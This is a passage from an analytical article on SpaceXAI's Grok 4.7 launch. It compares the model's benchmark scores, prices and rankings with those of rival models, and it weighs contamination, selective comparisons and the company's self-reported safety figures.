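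| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1, coding | 53 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, long command-line jobs | 10.6 | 20.3 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| CursorBench 4.0, coding | – | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| EEBench, electrical engineering | – | 53.0 | 64.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| AA Briefcase 1.1, office work | – | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
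| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | – | 15.8 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional, clinical reasoning | – | 48.5 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Musk's August forecast was wrong by SpaceXAI's own figures. Grok 4.7 came first on two of the seven tests, electrical engineering and legal work, while Fable 5.1 came first on four. Musk might have meant only the models available in August, which would exclude Fable 5.1, but Sol was already out and beat Grok 4.7 on DeepSWE and HealthBench.

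The improvement since July was still large. On DeepSWE 1.1, Grok went from 53% to 71% in 75 days, just past the 70% Fable 5 had scored when Grok 4.5 came out. Both Grok scores are from the same version of the test, so they measure progress better than the Intelligence Index does, provided SpaceXAI's test conditions were similar to Datacurve's. On the longer jobs in Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok's score more than tripled, but Fable 5.1 remained 20 points ahead. SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.7 at a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6 on every test except DeepSWE, so extra reasoning time may explain some of the difference between the two models' scores.

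Two tests in the table had caused problems in July. Cursor's own code had contaminated Grok 4.5's CursorBench results, and Cursor promised to keep that code out of future training data. Grok 4.7 has a new base model, so it may well be free of the problem. Grok 4.6 was Grok 4.5 with further training, so its score could still benefit if CursorBench 4.0 draws on the same code. SpaceXAI had also withdrawn a claim that Grok 4.5 ranked first on Harvey's legal test. Grok 4.7 leads that test by a wide margin but still failed about four-fifths of the tasks.

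As in July, SpaceXAI was selective in choosing rivals for comparison. Its chart of professional tasks included GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model newer than Sol, which Grok 4.7 beat by 1,695 to 1,542. Astra does not appear in the table of coding scores.

SiliconANGLE, which had led with price in July, put longer tasks and safety in its headline, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). SpaceXAI said it had built entirely new safeguards and that the model let through only 3.3% of risky cybersecurity requests in a test the company wrote itself. That figure is therefore open to the same doubt as the refusal rates in Grok 4.5's model card.

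### Prices and rankings late in the year

SpaceXAI's September table also lists Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, down from about $5 and $30 in July. A job with 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would now cost $6.00 with Sol instead of $8.00, compared with $2.60 for any of the three Grok models. The cut seems to support Jim Lundy of Aragon Research, who predicted in July that competitors would have to lower their prices. But AI companies often discount a model once they have a newer one to sell, and a price war would probably have affected Anthropic too, which charged the same $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5.

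In June, Musk promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. SpaceXAI missed that target in August, because Grok 4.6 was an existing model trained further, but it released three models in eleven weeks, each clearly better than the last.

In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index. Both were newer than the models SpaceXAI had chosen for its September comparison, so Grok 4.7's near-tie with Sol on coding was already much less meaningful.
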